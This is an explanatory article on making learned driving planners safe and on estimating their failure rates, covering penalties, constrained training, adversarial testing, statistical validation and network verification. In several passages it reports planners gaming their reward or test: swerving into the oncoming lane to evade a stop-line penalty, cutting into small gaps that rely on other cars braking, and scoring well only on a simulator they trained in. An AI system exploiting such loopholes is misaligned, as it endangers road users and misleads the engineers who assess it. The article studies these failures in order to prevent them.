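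Fixed penalties make planners safer. In an early demonstration, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) combined imitation of human driving with trial-and-error training that used a simple safety reward. Failures on the hardest scenarios fell by more than 38 percent. Developers can also add the penalty directly to the loss of a planner that learns from recordings. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) penalises every planned point that comes closer to another road user than a set distance, in proportion to the shortfall, and adds similar terms for leaving the road and for jerky motion. Serious failures, such as collisions and leaving the road, fell from 653 to 340 in 12,146 test scenes. The system also compares several paths before choosing one, and the paper does not report the two effects separately, so the penalties may account for only part of the improvement.

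*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes an intersection controller that learned to reduce both crossing time and collisions. Without a filter, it still had collisions in 4 of 100 simulated cases with three vehicles and in 15 of 100 with five. A fixed penalty does not limit the collision rate. It guarantees only that a perfectly trained planner makes the best trade-off between collisions and its other goals for that penalty.

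### Why a bigger penalty is not enough

To move the threshold in the example from 0.5 percent to 1 in 10 million, the developer would have to raise the collision penalty to

5 / (1/10,000,000) = 50 million points.

That number is easy to write into the objective but hard to learn from. At a risk of 1 in 10 million per turn, a million practice turns contain 0.1 collisions on average, and about nine in ten runs of that length contain none. Those collision-free runs would give the planner no way to distinguish that risk from zero.

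When a collision occurs, its penalty far outweighs everything else. To estimate the average penalty of a turn to within one point, a training run would need about 250 million turns. At ten seconds each, that is 79 years of driving, which a fast simulator like the one Sisask and colleagues used could simulate in a day or two. But the planner changes with every update, so the estimate soon goes out of date, and a simulator that renders camera images for an end-to-end system runs far more slowly. Rounding is also a problem. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, numbers near 50 million are four apart, so a total that includes a collision can record the five points for waiting only roughly.

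### A limit on the average

Instead of guessing a price, the developer can set a limit. A constrained objective maximises E[R] on condition that E[C] ≤ d, where d is the permitted average number of collisions per turn. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty that adjusts itself. Training raises

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

by changing the planner, and after each batch of practice it updates the multiplier:

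λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured collision rate − d)),

where η sets the size of the step. If the planner has too many collisions the price goes up, and if it has fewer than the limit the price comes down. Once training has settled, with accurate measurements, the average cost is within the limit.

Collisions are too rare for a single batch to measure their rate reliably. With a limit of one collision per 10 million turns and batches of a million turns, a planner ten times worse than the limit has no collisions in 37 percent of its batches, and after each of these the algorithm lowers the penalty multiplier. Any batch with a collision has a measured rate at least ten times the limit, which makes the multiplier jump, so it may keep swinging indefinitely.

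Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to respect the limit throughout training. Each update may change the planner's behaviour only slightly, by at most δ on a standard measure of difference, and must keep the predicted cost within the limit. In theory, the cost after an update is then at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount that training applies to later events and ε is the largest change, in any state, that the new planner's next action makes to expected future collisions. With typical values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.001, the bound allows 1.4 collisions more than the limit, which is no help to a developer aiming for 1 in 10 million.

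Even if the planner fully meets the limit, the limit applies only to its average risk. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 turns carry no risk, and the other is a turn into low sun with a 1 in 10,000 risk of collision. The average risk is 1 in 10 million, so the planner would meet a limit set at that level, although its passengers face a thousand times that risk on each low-sun turn. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) note in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that constrained training bounds the expected total cost but does not make each state safe. A developer can set a separate limit for low-sun turns, but only after someone identifies low sun as a problem.

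### Training on the worst drives

A tail-risk objective looks for bad drives without needing to know their cause. The most common one, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst fraction α of drives:

CVaR = min over z of { z + E[max(0, C − z)] / α }.

The best z is the cost that separates the worst drives from the others. A turn's cost could be the number of seconds by which it falls short of the required margin. If 999 turns meet the margin and one low-sun turn falls short by 2 seconds, the average cost is only 0.002 seconds, but the average over the worst 0.1 percent is 2 seconds. Training on CVaR would therefore concentrate on that turn.

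The advantage mostly disappears if only collisions are penalized. When fewer than 1 percent of drives contain one, the worst 1 percent includes every collision along with many uneventful drives, and CVaR equals the ordinary average multiplied by 100. Using it has the same effect as raising the penalty from 1,000 to 100,000 points, which is still far short of 50 million. A tail-risk objective therefore needs a graded penalty, based for example on how much margin was missing or on impact speed.

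If the CVaR of the penalty over the worst 1 percent of drives is below some value, then at most 1 percent of drives can have a penalty above that value, provided the practice drives resemble the real ones and there are enough of them to measure the tail. Shrinking the tail fraction α moves the objective towards the single worst drive. Training only against that drive would teach the car never to turn, since an oncoming driver could always accelerate. Responsibility-sensitive safety avoids this by limiting what the planner has to expect of other drivers.

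### Penalising near misses

Near misses are far more common than collisions, so a planner can learn from them in a reasonable time. Suppose 1 in 10,000 turns with too small a margin ends in a collision. To keep the collision risk below 1 in 10 million, the planner has to keep the risk of a near miss below 1 in 1,000. If the penalty for waiting is still 5 points, a near-miss penalty of 5,000 points sets that limit. A million practice turns at the limit would contain an average of 1,000 near misses, compared with 0.1 collisions.

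The developer's definition of a near miss matters a great deal. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) compared three definitions on simulated maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany, training ten planners with each. The first penalised closeness to the lane boundary and a short time to collision, assuming constant speeds. The second penalised actions that reduced the safety margin too quickly in the next tenth of a second. The third was based on whether every vehicle could still brake to a standstill along its route without touching anything.

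| Penalty | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, new map |
|---|---|---|
| Short time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Margin in the next step | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Room to brake to a standstill | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The braking penalty works better because it applies while the planner can still brake in time. A penalty based only on the next step may apply only when even the hardest braking is not enough. The planners trained with the braking penalty drove more slowly during training, but in the test about as many vehicles reached their destinations as with the other two. On a map they had not seen, all the planners had collisions, and the best group had about twelve times as many per kilometre as on its training map.

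A planner can also learn to avoid a near-miss penalty without becoming correspondingly safer, so the assumed ratio of 1 in 10,000 may not hold after training. For example, a planner might have one collision in a million turns, with four-fifths of its collisions following a small margin to an oncoming car and the rest involving cyclists, which the penalty does not cover. Training could remove every near miss on the developer's list and still leave one collision in 5 million turns, which is twice the limit.

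Planners can also rely on other road users to avoid collisions. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout with their trained planners, this time with a safety filter switched on. There were no collisions and the median journey was 14 percent shorter, mostly because the planners entered smaller gaps in traffic. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the planners did so half the time when it was only 1.4 seconds away. In one case the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. The filter allowed this because its rules cover collisions but not right of way. The simulated cars could respond in time because they all shared their positions and routes by radio, but a human driver might not brake soon enough.

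The remedy is to add right of way to the rule and keep looking for other omissions. A planner may go as far as swinging into the oncoming lane to exploit an omission, as Sisask and colleagues' planners did to avoid a stop line.

### Making practice harder

More dangerous practice scenes can also make up for the shortage of collisions. If a scene raises the risk of a collision during a turn from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the same planner will have about 1,000 collisions in a million practice turns.

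Hu and colleagues train a second network to create such scenes. It selects up to eight road users most relevant to the planner's current behaviour, then changes their speeds, when they appear, or the planner's own starting state. The simulator runs the same planner through the original and altered scenes and gives each run a threat score based on the time to collision, the distances to other road users and the road edge, and any collision or departure from the road. The most dangerous moments count most, so a brief emergency is unlikely to be averaged away by a long quiet stretch. The score also rises if the threat level swings sharply during the run. The second network gets a larger reward the more its changes raise the threat, and training uses a growing share of the most threatening scenes.

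With these scenes, the planner learned to avoid collisions in about half the simulated distance that ordinary training needed. On the harder part of NAVSIM v2, a standard driving benchmark, it scored 96.7 percent for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 94.5 percent for the best rival listed. However, it had the advantage of receiving exact positions and speeds from the simulator, while most rivals used camera images. The paper also reports results with parts of the method removed, but those three rows are identical to the rows for three rival systems, so they are not evidence of what the targeting contributes.

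The second network, which creates the adversarial scenes, is rewarded for danger, so it may produce collisions that no driver could avoid, such as hitting a car that appears five metres ahead at full speed. Penalising the planner for these collisions does not improve its driving and may make it too cautious everywhere. Limiting how far a scene may change reduces this problem. The network can also change only what its designers allow. Hu and colleagues' network changes speeds, timing and starting states, so it would not expose planner errors caused by low sun.

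Self-play produces difficult traffic without a separate network, because the other cars are still learning too and make mistakes. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a planner entirely from rewards and penalties over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any human driving data. It averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation, or about 153,000 hours. If fewer than 1 in 65 of those incidents were fatal collisions caused by the planner, it would meet the illustrative limit of one in 10 million hours in simulation. But cars that learn together can also settle on habits that work only among themselves, like the small gaps in the Aachen roundabout, and the simulation results may not hold on real roads.

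### Training with a filter, then taking it away

A developer can also put a monitor into the simulator and remove it before the car goes on sale, hoping that the planner will have learned to follow its rules. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on robots. Its filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary with unsafe ones. The filter lets h fall no faster than αh per second. If h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α = 1, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 1 metre away at up to 1 metre per second.

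If the planner proposes something faster, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the limit, and training subtracts points for needing it:

penalty = min(s, 0) + exp(−‖v − v′‖² / σ²) − 1,

where s is negative by the amount that the proposal breaks the limit, v is the proposed velocity, v′ is the corrected one and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A proposal of 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres breaks the limit by 1, and with σ = 0.5 the penalty is about −1.98. In their navigation test Yang and colleagues multiplied this by 100, whereas hitting an obstacle cost a single point, so most of the safety signal came from the filter's corrections.

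They tested each version in 1,000 random simulated courses, and the table gives the share in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, a robot that had trained with it but without the penalty did worse than one that had never had a filter. It had come to depend on the filter's corrections. Adding the penalty fixed most of this, but removing the filter still raised failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000. The penalty alone did almost as well as both together, and the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the filter's contribution was clearer, at about 4 points.

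The method also ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with no filter running. The robot steered round obstacles even when its commands directed it into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps on which a robot trained without the barrier terms stumbled. These demonstrations had no success rates, so they show that the method can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

Gadipudi and colleagues explain why removing a filter can go so badly. If a filter turns proposals of 60, 80 and 100 km/h into the same safe 40, training doesn't teach the planner to propose the slowest. The filter also keeps the car out of near-collisions, so the planner gets no training in recovering from them. In their simulations of small robots crossing each other's paths, those trained with one standard learning method collided in 98 percent of episodes after the researchers removed the filter.

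Their remedy is to train the planner to copy the filter's corrected actions and to query the filter on thousands of invented near-collisions. Planners trained this way, using local sensing, had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter. By the usual rule for failure-free tests, that supports a claim of at most about one collision in 600 episodes. When they trained a planner with three robots and tested it with sixteen, 7 percent of episodes had collisions.

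They also prove a bound on the chance of violating a given constraint at each step:

probability ≤ K × E[ν²] / (αm)²,

where ν is how far the planner breaks the filter's limit, E averages ν² over the invented states, m is the safety margin in metres, and K is how many times more often the robot may meet any kind of state in use than in those invented states. The bound is useful because it connects a training error to a collision probability, but it is hard to reach car-like targets with it. With αm = 0.1 metres per second, K = 10 and a turn of 110 steps, a limit of 1 in 10 million would require a typical violation of about a thousandth of a millimetre per second. The proof also assumes robots that can change velocity instantly, which a car cannot.

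Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents in a snake game with all filters turned off. The agent trained without a filter did best, even against one that had lost 100 points for every blocked move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that agents kept performing better after their filter was removed, especially if it was phased out gradually, but the comparison did not measure safety. Whatever the experiments show, the proven guarantee applies to the filtered action and not to the planner itself, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out.

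Xu and colleagues ran the same test on simulated vehicles. They further trained planners that often crashed, with the braking filter on and a penalty each time it corrected them, then tested them without the filter. Collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, and more vehicles reached their destinations, so the planners had not simply learned to stop. Further training with the old time-to-collision penalty and no filter reduced collisions only to 0.59 per kilometre.

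Training with the braking penalty and no filter reduced collisions about as much as training with the filter. The filter's main benefit was that no vehicle crashed during training, which matters for a real robot but hardly at all in a simulator. For a car planner that learns in simulation, a well-designed penalty may therefore provide most of the benefit of a temporary filter. With either method, the planners still hit another vehicle or a lane boundary about once every 25 kilometres, in traffic where every vehicle was connected and there were no pedestrians. That is a 22-fold improvement, compared with a factor of 1,000 for the monitor in the earlier calculation. The original crash-prone planners had no collisions in the tests when the braking filter was left on.

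## Estimating how often the trained planner fails

The Aachen planners collide so often that a few hundred kilometres of driving are enough to measure their collision rate. But a planner that meets the limit of one fatal collision in 10 million hours will almost never fail during testing, so the tester has to work out what a long run without failures shows about its failure rate.

### The zero-failure formula

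Let p be the probability of a fatal at-fault collision in any one hour. The probability of driving n hours without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester drives until a planner with exactly that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p.

For a rate of 1 in 10 million hours, that is 30 million hours. The requirement rises to about 47 million hours if the tester plans for one collision during testing, and to 63 million for two.

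The 95 percent confidence level means that a planner worse than the limit would pass the test less than one time in 20, but a planner that passed doesn't necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being safe. The test also fails many good planners. One that is twice as safe as the limit has a 22 percent chance of getting through 30 million hours without a fatal collision, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance.

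In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the average speed in the AAA survey, it would take about 8.9 million hours, so demonstrating the illustrative limit would take 3.4 times as much driving.

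Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only showing that it is below some value. That would take 400 years, with about 96 deaths expected. Injuries and minor crashes are common enough to measure in a few million miles, but their rates are little help in estimating the death rate unless the same errors cause both. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that gauging safety accurately could be impossible until a great many of these cars are on the road.

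The formula assumes that the software stays the same, that test driving resembles driving in service, and that failures are independent. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, on a mailing list as accepting RAND's conclusion provided that neither the system nor its use changes. Retraining the planner or moving the fleet to a city with more low sun breaks that condition.

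The assumption that failures are independent is easier to overlook. If a hundred cars drive west on the same bright evening, one weakness can cause ten failures within an hour and then none for months. When failures come in clusters of ten, the gaps between clusters are ten times as long as the average rate suggests, so a test without failures has to last 300 million hours to support the same claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this clustering with an extra unknown, the probability that a failure directly follows another failure.

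### Weighting scenarios by exposure

Most hours on the road contain nothing difficult, so developers prefer to test selected scenarios. To turn the results into a failure rate, they need to know how often each kind of scenario occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall rate as

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

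where w is the share of driving that each class of scenario makes up and f is the planner's failure rate within that class.

This could greatly reduce simulation time. The car in the earlier example makes one turn an hour and faces low sun in 5 percent of its turns. If low-sun turns were the only dangerous part of its driving, the planner could fail in one of every 500,000 of them and still meet the limit. By the zero-failure formula, the developer would need to simulate 1.5 million low-sun turns without a failure. At ten seconds each, that would take about 4,200 hours, compared with 30 million hours of ordinary driving.

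Nearly all of that saving depends on the claim that nothing else is dangerous. If the developer tests ordinary turns just as lightly, the failure rate could still be 19 times the limit after 1.5 million turns without a failure. The weights matter too, since the failure rate depends on where the car drives.

Zhao and colleagues point out that scenario coverage measures which conditions the tests have exercised and doesn't estimate the remaining risk. Covering every scenario on the list is therefore not enough reason for a developer to stop testing. For example, a library can include low sun, white vans and 5.4-second gaps without including all three together.

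In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60 percent of faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing them hardly improved reliability. Scenario tests may not even be the best way to find faults. Suppose a planner has a single fault, confined to one class of scenario, and the developer divides the tests equally among 100 classes, so that each gets 1 percent of them. If the faulty class makes up 0.1 percent of real driving, it gets ten times as many tests as random driving would give it, and scenario testing is more likely to find the fault. If the class makes up 10 percent, random driving is more likely to find it.

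### Importance sampling

The crash rate is an average over everything that happens in normal traffic. As *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) explains, the simplest way to estimate it is to simulate normal traffic and count the share of runs that end in a crash. With importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous events more common than they really are and then corrects for it. Each crash counts as

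(probability of the scenario in real traffic) / (probability of the scenario in the test).

For example, if an oncoming driver speeds up during 1 in 10,000 turns, and the planner collides in 1 in 1,000 of those cases and never otherwise, the true rate is one collision in 10 million turns. A simulation of normal traffic would need 10 million turns, on average, to produce one collision.

The tester instead runs 100,000 turns and makes the oncoming driver speed up in half of them:

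- The 50,000 turns with an accelerating driver produce about 50 collisions.
- The test made these turns 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each collision counts as 1/5,000.
- The weighted total is 50/5,000 = 0.01 collisions in 100,000 turns, or 1 in 10 million.

The estimate is correct after 1 percent of the turns, and it looks precise because it is based on 50 collisions. But the other 50,000 turns, in which the driver did not speed up, had no collisions, and by the zero-failure formula that shows only that their collision rate is below about 1 in 17,000. A single collision among them would count double, because the test made these turns half as common as they really are, and would raise the estimate from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 50,000. The narrow margin of error therefore covers only the danger the tester anticipated, which was the driver speeding up.

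No weighting can correct for a type of scenario that the simulator never produces. A simulation without low sun gives the same failure estimate for a planner that handles glare perfectly and for one that always misjudges it.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling becomes harder in longer scenes with several vehicles, because the weights of successive moments multiply. If each of 100 moments has a weight of 0.9 or 1.1, the weight of the whole scene can range from 0.00003 to 14,000, so a handful of runs may determine the estimate.

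Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, use learning to decide when the surrounding traffic should become dangerous. They train the background vehicles on naturalistic driving data after removing the long stretches in which nothing critical happens. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives a driver running a red light as an example of what they keep. The background vehicles learn to create danger at these critical moments, so the test vehicle meets more dangerous events in less time.

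Feng and colleagues report that this makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster "without loss of unbiasedness". If the same speedup applied to the illustrative limit, the 30 million hours would fall to between 300 and 30,000. Feng and colleagues also tested a car running the Autoware driving software on real tracks, with simulated traffic added through augmented reality.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repeated evaluations, but a single evaluation can miss a rare failure with a large weight and come out far too low. The estimate is also unbiased only relative to the traffic model. As with Hu and colleagues' altered scenes, changing how other vehicles drive will not expose errors caused by low sun.

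### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for the planner to fail. A second algorithm chooses small disturbances at each moment, such as another car braking or an error in a measured speed. It earns points for causing a collision and loses points for disturbances that would be improbable in real traffic. The probability of the failure it finds sets a minimum for the planner's failure rate, because there may be other ways to fail. A search that finds no failure does not set a maximum, because it may have missed failures that exist.

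*DeepQTest* (2023) uses a related method, with reinforcement learning and recorded San Francisco weather, to search for collisions by Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving system. The search took 10.57 seconds on average to trigger a realistic collision. This figure measures the search's efficiency and can't be used to estimate how often Apollo would crash in San Francisco.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) also tested Apollo but used the planner's source code to guide the search. Apollo classifies each situation as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and its code allows 80 transitions between them. *SafePlanner* could test only 30 of these, partly because its simulator's maps lacked details that the others needed. Combining the 30 transitions with 32 ways for one other vehicle to behave gave 712 starting scenarios. A genetic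 algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre, and kept the versions that scored as more hazardous.

In 20,635 tests, Apollo collided, got stuck or failed to complete its task 520 times. Kim and colleagues traced these failures to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In one case, the car recalculated its route just after its nose had crossed a stop line. The planner no longer recognised the stop sign as the reason for waiting, so it never removed the virtual wall it had placed there, and the car did not move. In another, Apollo detected a stopped vehicle 20 metres ahead and had room to brake, but the part of the planner that smooths the ride prevented it from braking hard enough.

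At most 113 of the 520 failures were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck or did not finish its task. The failure rate of 2.5 percent (520 in 20,635) is not an estimate of how often Apollo fails on the road, because the search favoured dangerous scenarios and Kim and colleagues did not weight them by how often they occur on the road. Their tests included unprotected left turns but no oncoming cars, since the other vehicle always travelled in the same direction as the test car. A planner that misjudged every gap in oncoming traffic could therefore have passed.

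The search worked well for the failures it could reach. In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found 40 percent as many distinct faults as the search did. But Apollo's planner consists largely of rules that engineers can read, so the researchers could extract the scene transitions from its code and patch four of the causes. A neural planner has no such list of transitions, and a developer would have to fix its faults by retraining.

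### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin for future predictions, and it doesn't require the predictions to be accurate. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, applied it to 300 recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore from the nuPlan dataset, using one planning decision from each drive. For each decision, the planner chose a four-second path from 15 candidates, and they predicted how close that path would come to other road users. They then compared the prediction with where those road users actually went.

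Chang and Ahmed used half of the drives for calibration. They ranked these 150 decisions by how much the prediction had overestimated the clearance. For a 90 percent guarantee, they took the 136th smallest overestimate, 1.43 metres, and subtracted it from every new prediction. A path with a predicted clearance of 2 metres is therefore certified for a clearance of at least 0.57 metres.

For a new drive from the same mix of conditions, the true clearance is guaranteed to be at least the certified clearance with a probability of 90 percent or more. This held in 93.3 percent of the other 150 drives. Basing the predictions on the average of the worst futures (CVaR) reduced the correction to 0.03 metres and raised the share of paths with a certified clearance of zero or more from 68.7 to 87.3 percent.

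This is an average over all drives, so it may not hold in each city. In Singapore alone, the correction for the ordinary predictions was 2.70 metres, compared with 0.15 in Pittsburgh. It also doesn't mean that 90 percent of certified paths are safe. It limits how often a path is both certified and unsafe to 10 percent of all drives. If only 20 percent of paths received certificates, half of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. (In the actual tests, no more than 3 of the 150 drives had a certified path that overlapped another road user.)

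The guaranteed error probabilities are also far higher than a safety case can accept. With n calibration drives, the smallest error probability that the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.7 percent for 150 drives. A guarantee of 1 in 10 million would take about 10 million drives, so conformal prediction still requires a very large sample.

Chang and Ahmed make no claim for closed-loop driving, in which the planner's decisions depend on one another and may lead it into situations unlike those used for calibration. They write that extending the guarantee would require freezing the whole driving policy and calibrating it on complete simulated drives from separate sessions. They also ran 50 closed-loop scenarios with an uncalibrated rule that replaced some of the planner's paths, but the collision results did not change.

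### When the planner has learned the test

All these methods assume that the test is new to the planner. That is hard to ensure when the planner learned to be safe in a simulator, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score there, even if it works only in that simulator. If the developer measures safety with the same tools, the result may show only that the planner learned to score well in the simulator.

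The scoring rule can cause this. A test with the same stop-line penalty as Sisask and colleagues' simulator would have recorded their planners' swerves into the oncoming lane as lawful.

Testing in a shared simulator can miss errors even when the scoring rule is right. If the planner has learned to rely on other cars braking for it, as in the Aachen roundabout, more hours of testing in that simulator will not reveal the problem.

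Ordinary debugging with a shared scenario library may bias the failure estimate. For example, a planner that fails once in a million turns will fail about 30 turns in a fixed library of 30 million. The developer adds those 30 to the training set, and the retrained planner passes all 30 million, which seems to support a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. But if the planner learned little beyond those 30 cases, its real rate may be 1 in 1.1 million, nine times that limit.

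Even passing a fresh test is weak evidence if the developer can keep training and testing new planners until one passes. A planner whose failure rate is just above the limit has a 5 percent chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure. If the developer trains 20 such planners and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. An assessor who sees only the successful run will mistake it for strong evidence.

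Chang and Ahmed's guarantee explicitly requires that the whole procedure for choosing a path be fixed without using the calibration results. A developer who adjusts the planner after seeing those results has to calibrate again with new drives.

### Keeping the tests separate

A developer can withhold some scenarios from training and use them only for the final test. This works until the planner fails one. The developer can't responsibly ignore a fatal error, but once engineers have used the scenario to correct the planner, it is no longer a fair test of the next version. A simulator can easily generate new random scenarios, which prevents the planner from memorising particular cases, but these scenarios won't cover situations that the generator leaves out.

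A second simulator helps with this, especially if another team built it with different traffic and sensor models. If a planner has one serious near miss per 10,000 turns in the simulator it trained in and 20 in the other, it has probably learned something peculiar to the first. Similar results are reassuring but prove less, since both teams may have assumed that drivers always brake. (Whether either rate matches the real one is a separate problem.)

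The assessor can also choose the tests, drawing scenarios at random in proportion to exposure only after the developer has handed over a frozen copy of the network. The assessor can run a separate search for failures too, but should keep those results out of the estimated rate unless they are correctly weighted. To allow for repeated attempts, the assessor can demand more evidence from each one. Keeping the total chance of passing a bad planner in 20 attempts to at most 5 percent requires 99.75 percent confidence from each attempt, which takes about 6/p hours instead of 3/p. Doubling the test to 60 million hours is practical in a fast simulator but impossible on the road.

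Each retraining calls for new evidence, even if earlier versions showed a trend of improvement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that reliability doesn't always improve steadily, so a predicted trend is not enough and each version needs some road testing. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over, and recommend using them to help plan tests.

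### Reusing earlier evidence

Starting again from zero after every update seems wasteful when the new planner closely resembles the old one. Bayesian statistics can use the earlier evidence by updating a prior belief about the failure rate with test results. But when a test produces no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution.

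Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a strict engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above the limit p. After n hours without a failure, the confidence that the planner meets the limit is

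θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

A long clean record is much less likely at the higher rate, so as n grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks and the confidence rises.

The 2020 paper applies this to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, with a goal 100 times stricter. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. One who starts 10 percent confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

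For the illustrative limit, again with a goal 100 times stricter, the same formula gives 7.5 million hours of driving for a prior confidence of 90 percent, 30 million for 50 percent and 52 million for 10 percent. An assessor who is already 95 percent confident needs no driving, so most of the argument has to justify the prior.

For an update, the assessor also states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table assumes that the old version has just passed with a prior confidence of 90 percent. The miles come from the paper and are based on the human death rate. The hours come from applying the same formulas to the illustrative limit.

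| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death | Extra hours without a fatal collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 2 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 19 million |

The last row requires more driving than the old version originally needed, because the old version started with 90 percent confidence that it met the strict goal, whereas the new one has only an 80 percent chance of being as good as the old one. For a neural planner, the developer would have to justify 99 percent confidence that retraining did no harm, and passing all the old tests isn't enough if the developer used those tests in training.

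The 2020 paper warns that the worst-case prior for one measure of safety can be too optimistic for another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines another source of false optimism, records that count errors without giving their type. In its example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log gives only the total of four errors, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to interpret the data cautiously. A planner's log should likewise distinguish needless waiting from turning into a gap that is too short.

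The 2020 paper suggests that the 90 percent prior confidence in its example could come from simple safety channels that back up the learned system, involve no machine learning and are easier to verify. The planner in question has no such monitor, so its developer has to find that confidence elsewhere. Simulation can supply some of it, provided that the planner has not learned the test and that nobody counts the same simulated hours again as test results. Mathematical proofs about the network could supply more.

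## Proving properties of a neural planner

Thirty million simulated hours still cover only the situations that the simulator happens to produce. A proof covers every input in a set that the developer describes mathematically, including inputs nobody has tried. It has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where X is the set of inputs, f the network and Y the set of acceptable outputs. For the unprotected turn, X could be every gap between 4 and 6.5 seconds, and Y the decision to wait. A developer can also try to prove something about the resulting motion, such as that the car never crosses the stop line while it is supposed to wait. That needs a model of the vehicle as well as the network, because each output changes the next input.

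### Bounding a network's output

Take a toy planner that receives one number, the gap g in seconds, and has two neurons:

a = max(0, g − 3)

b = max(0, g − 5)

score = a − 0.5b − 3

The planner turns if the score is positive. The score reaches zero at a gap of 7 seconds, so the planner waits if the gap is shorter. A person can easily work this out from the weights of two neurons but not from those of millions, so a verifier (a program that tries to prove such properties) has to calculate with ranges instead.

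The simplest ranges are interval bounds, which track only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. For gaps from 4 to 6.5 seconds:

- a lies between 1 and 3.5.
- b lies between 0 and 1.5.
- The score lies between 1 − 0.75 − 3 = −2.75 and 3.5 − 0 − 3 = 0.5.

The proof fails because the upper bound is positive, even though the highest score the planner can produce is −0.25. The calculation paired the value of a at 6.5 seconds with the value of b at 5 seconds or less, and no single gap produces both values.

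Current verifiers avoid much of this looseness by recording how each neuron depends on the input, with a straight line above and below it. Here a equals g − 3 over the whole range and b is never less than g − 5, so

score ≤ (g − 3) − 0.5(g − 5) − 3 = 0.5g − 3.5.

At 6.5 seconds this is −0.25, which proves that the planner waits. If linear bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each piece separately. In the toy planner, even interval bounds succeed once the range is split into ten quarter-second pieces. But splitting each input into ten pieces produces 100,000 boxes for five inputs, and far too many to check for a camera image.

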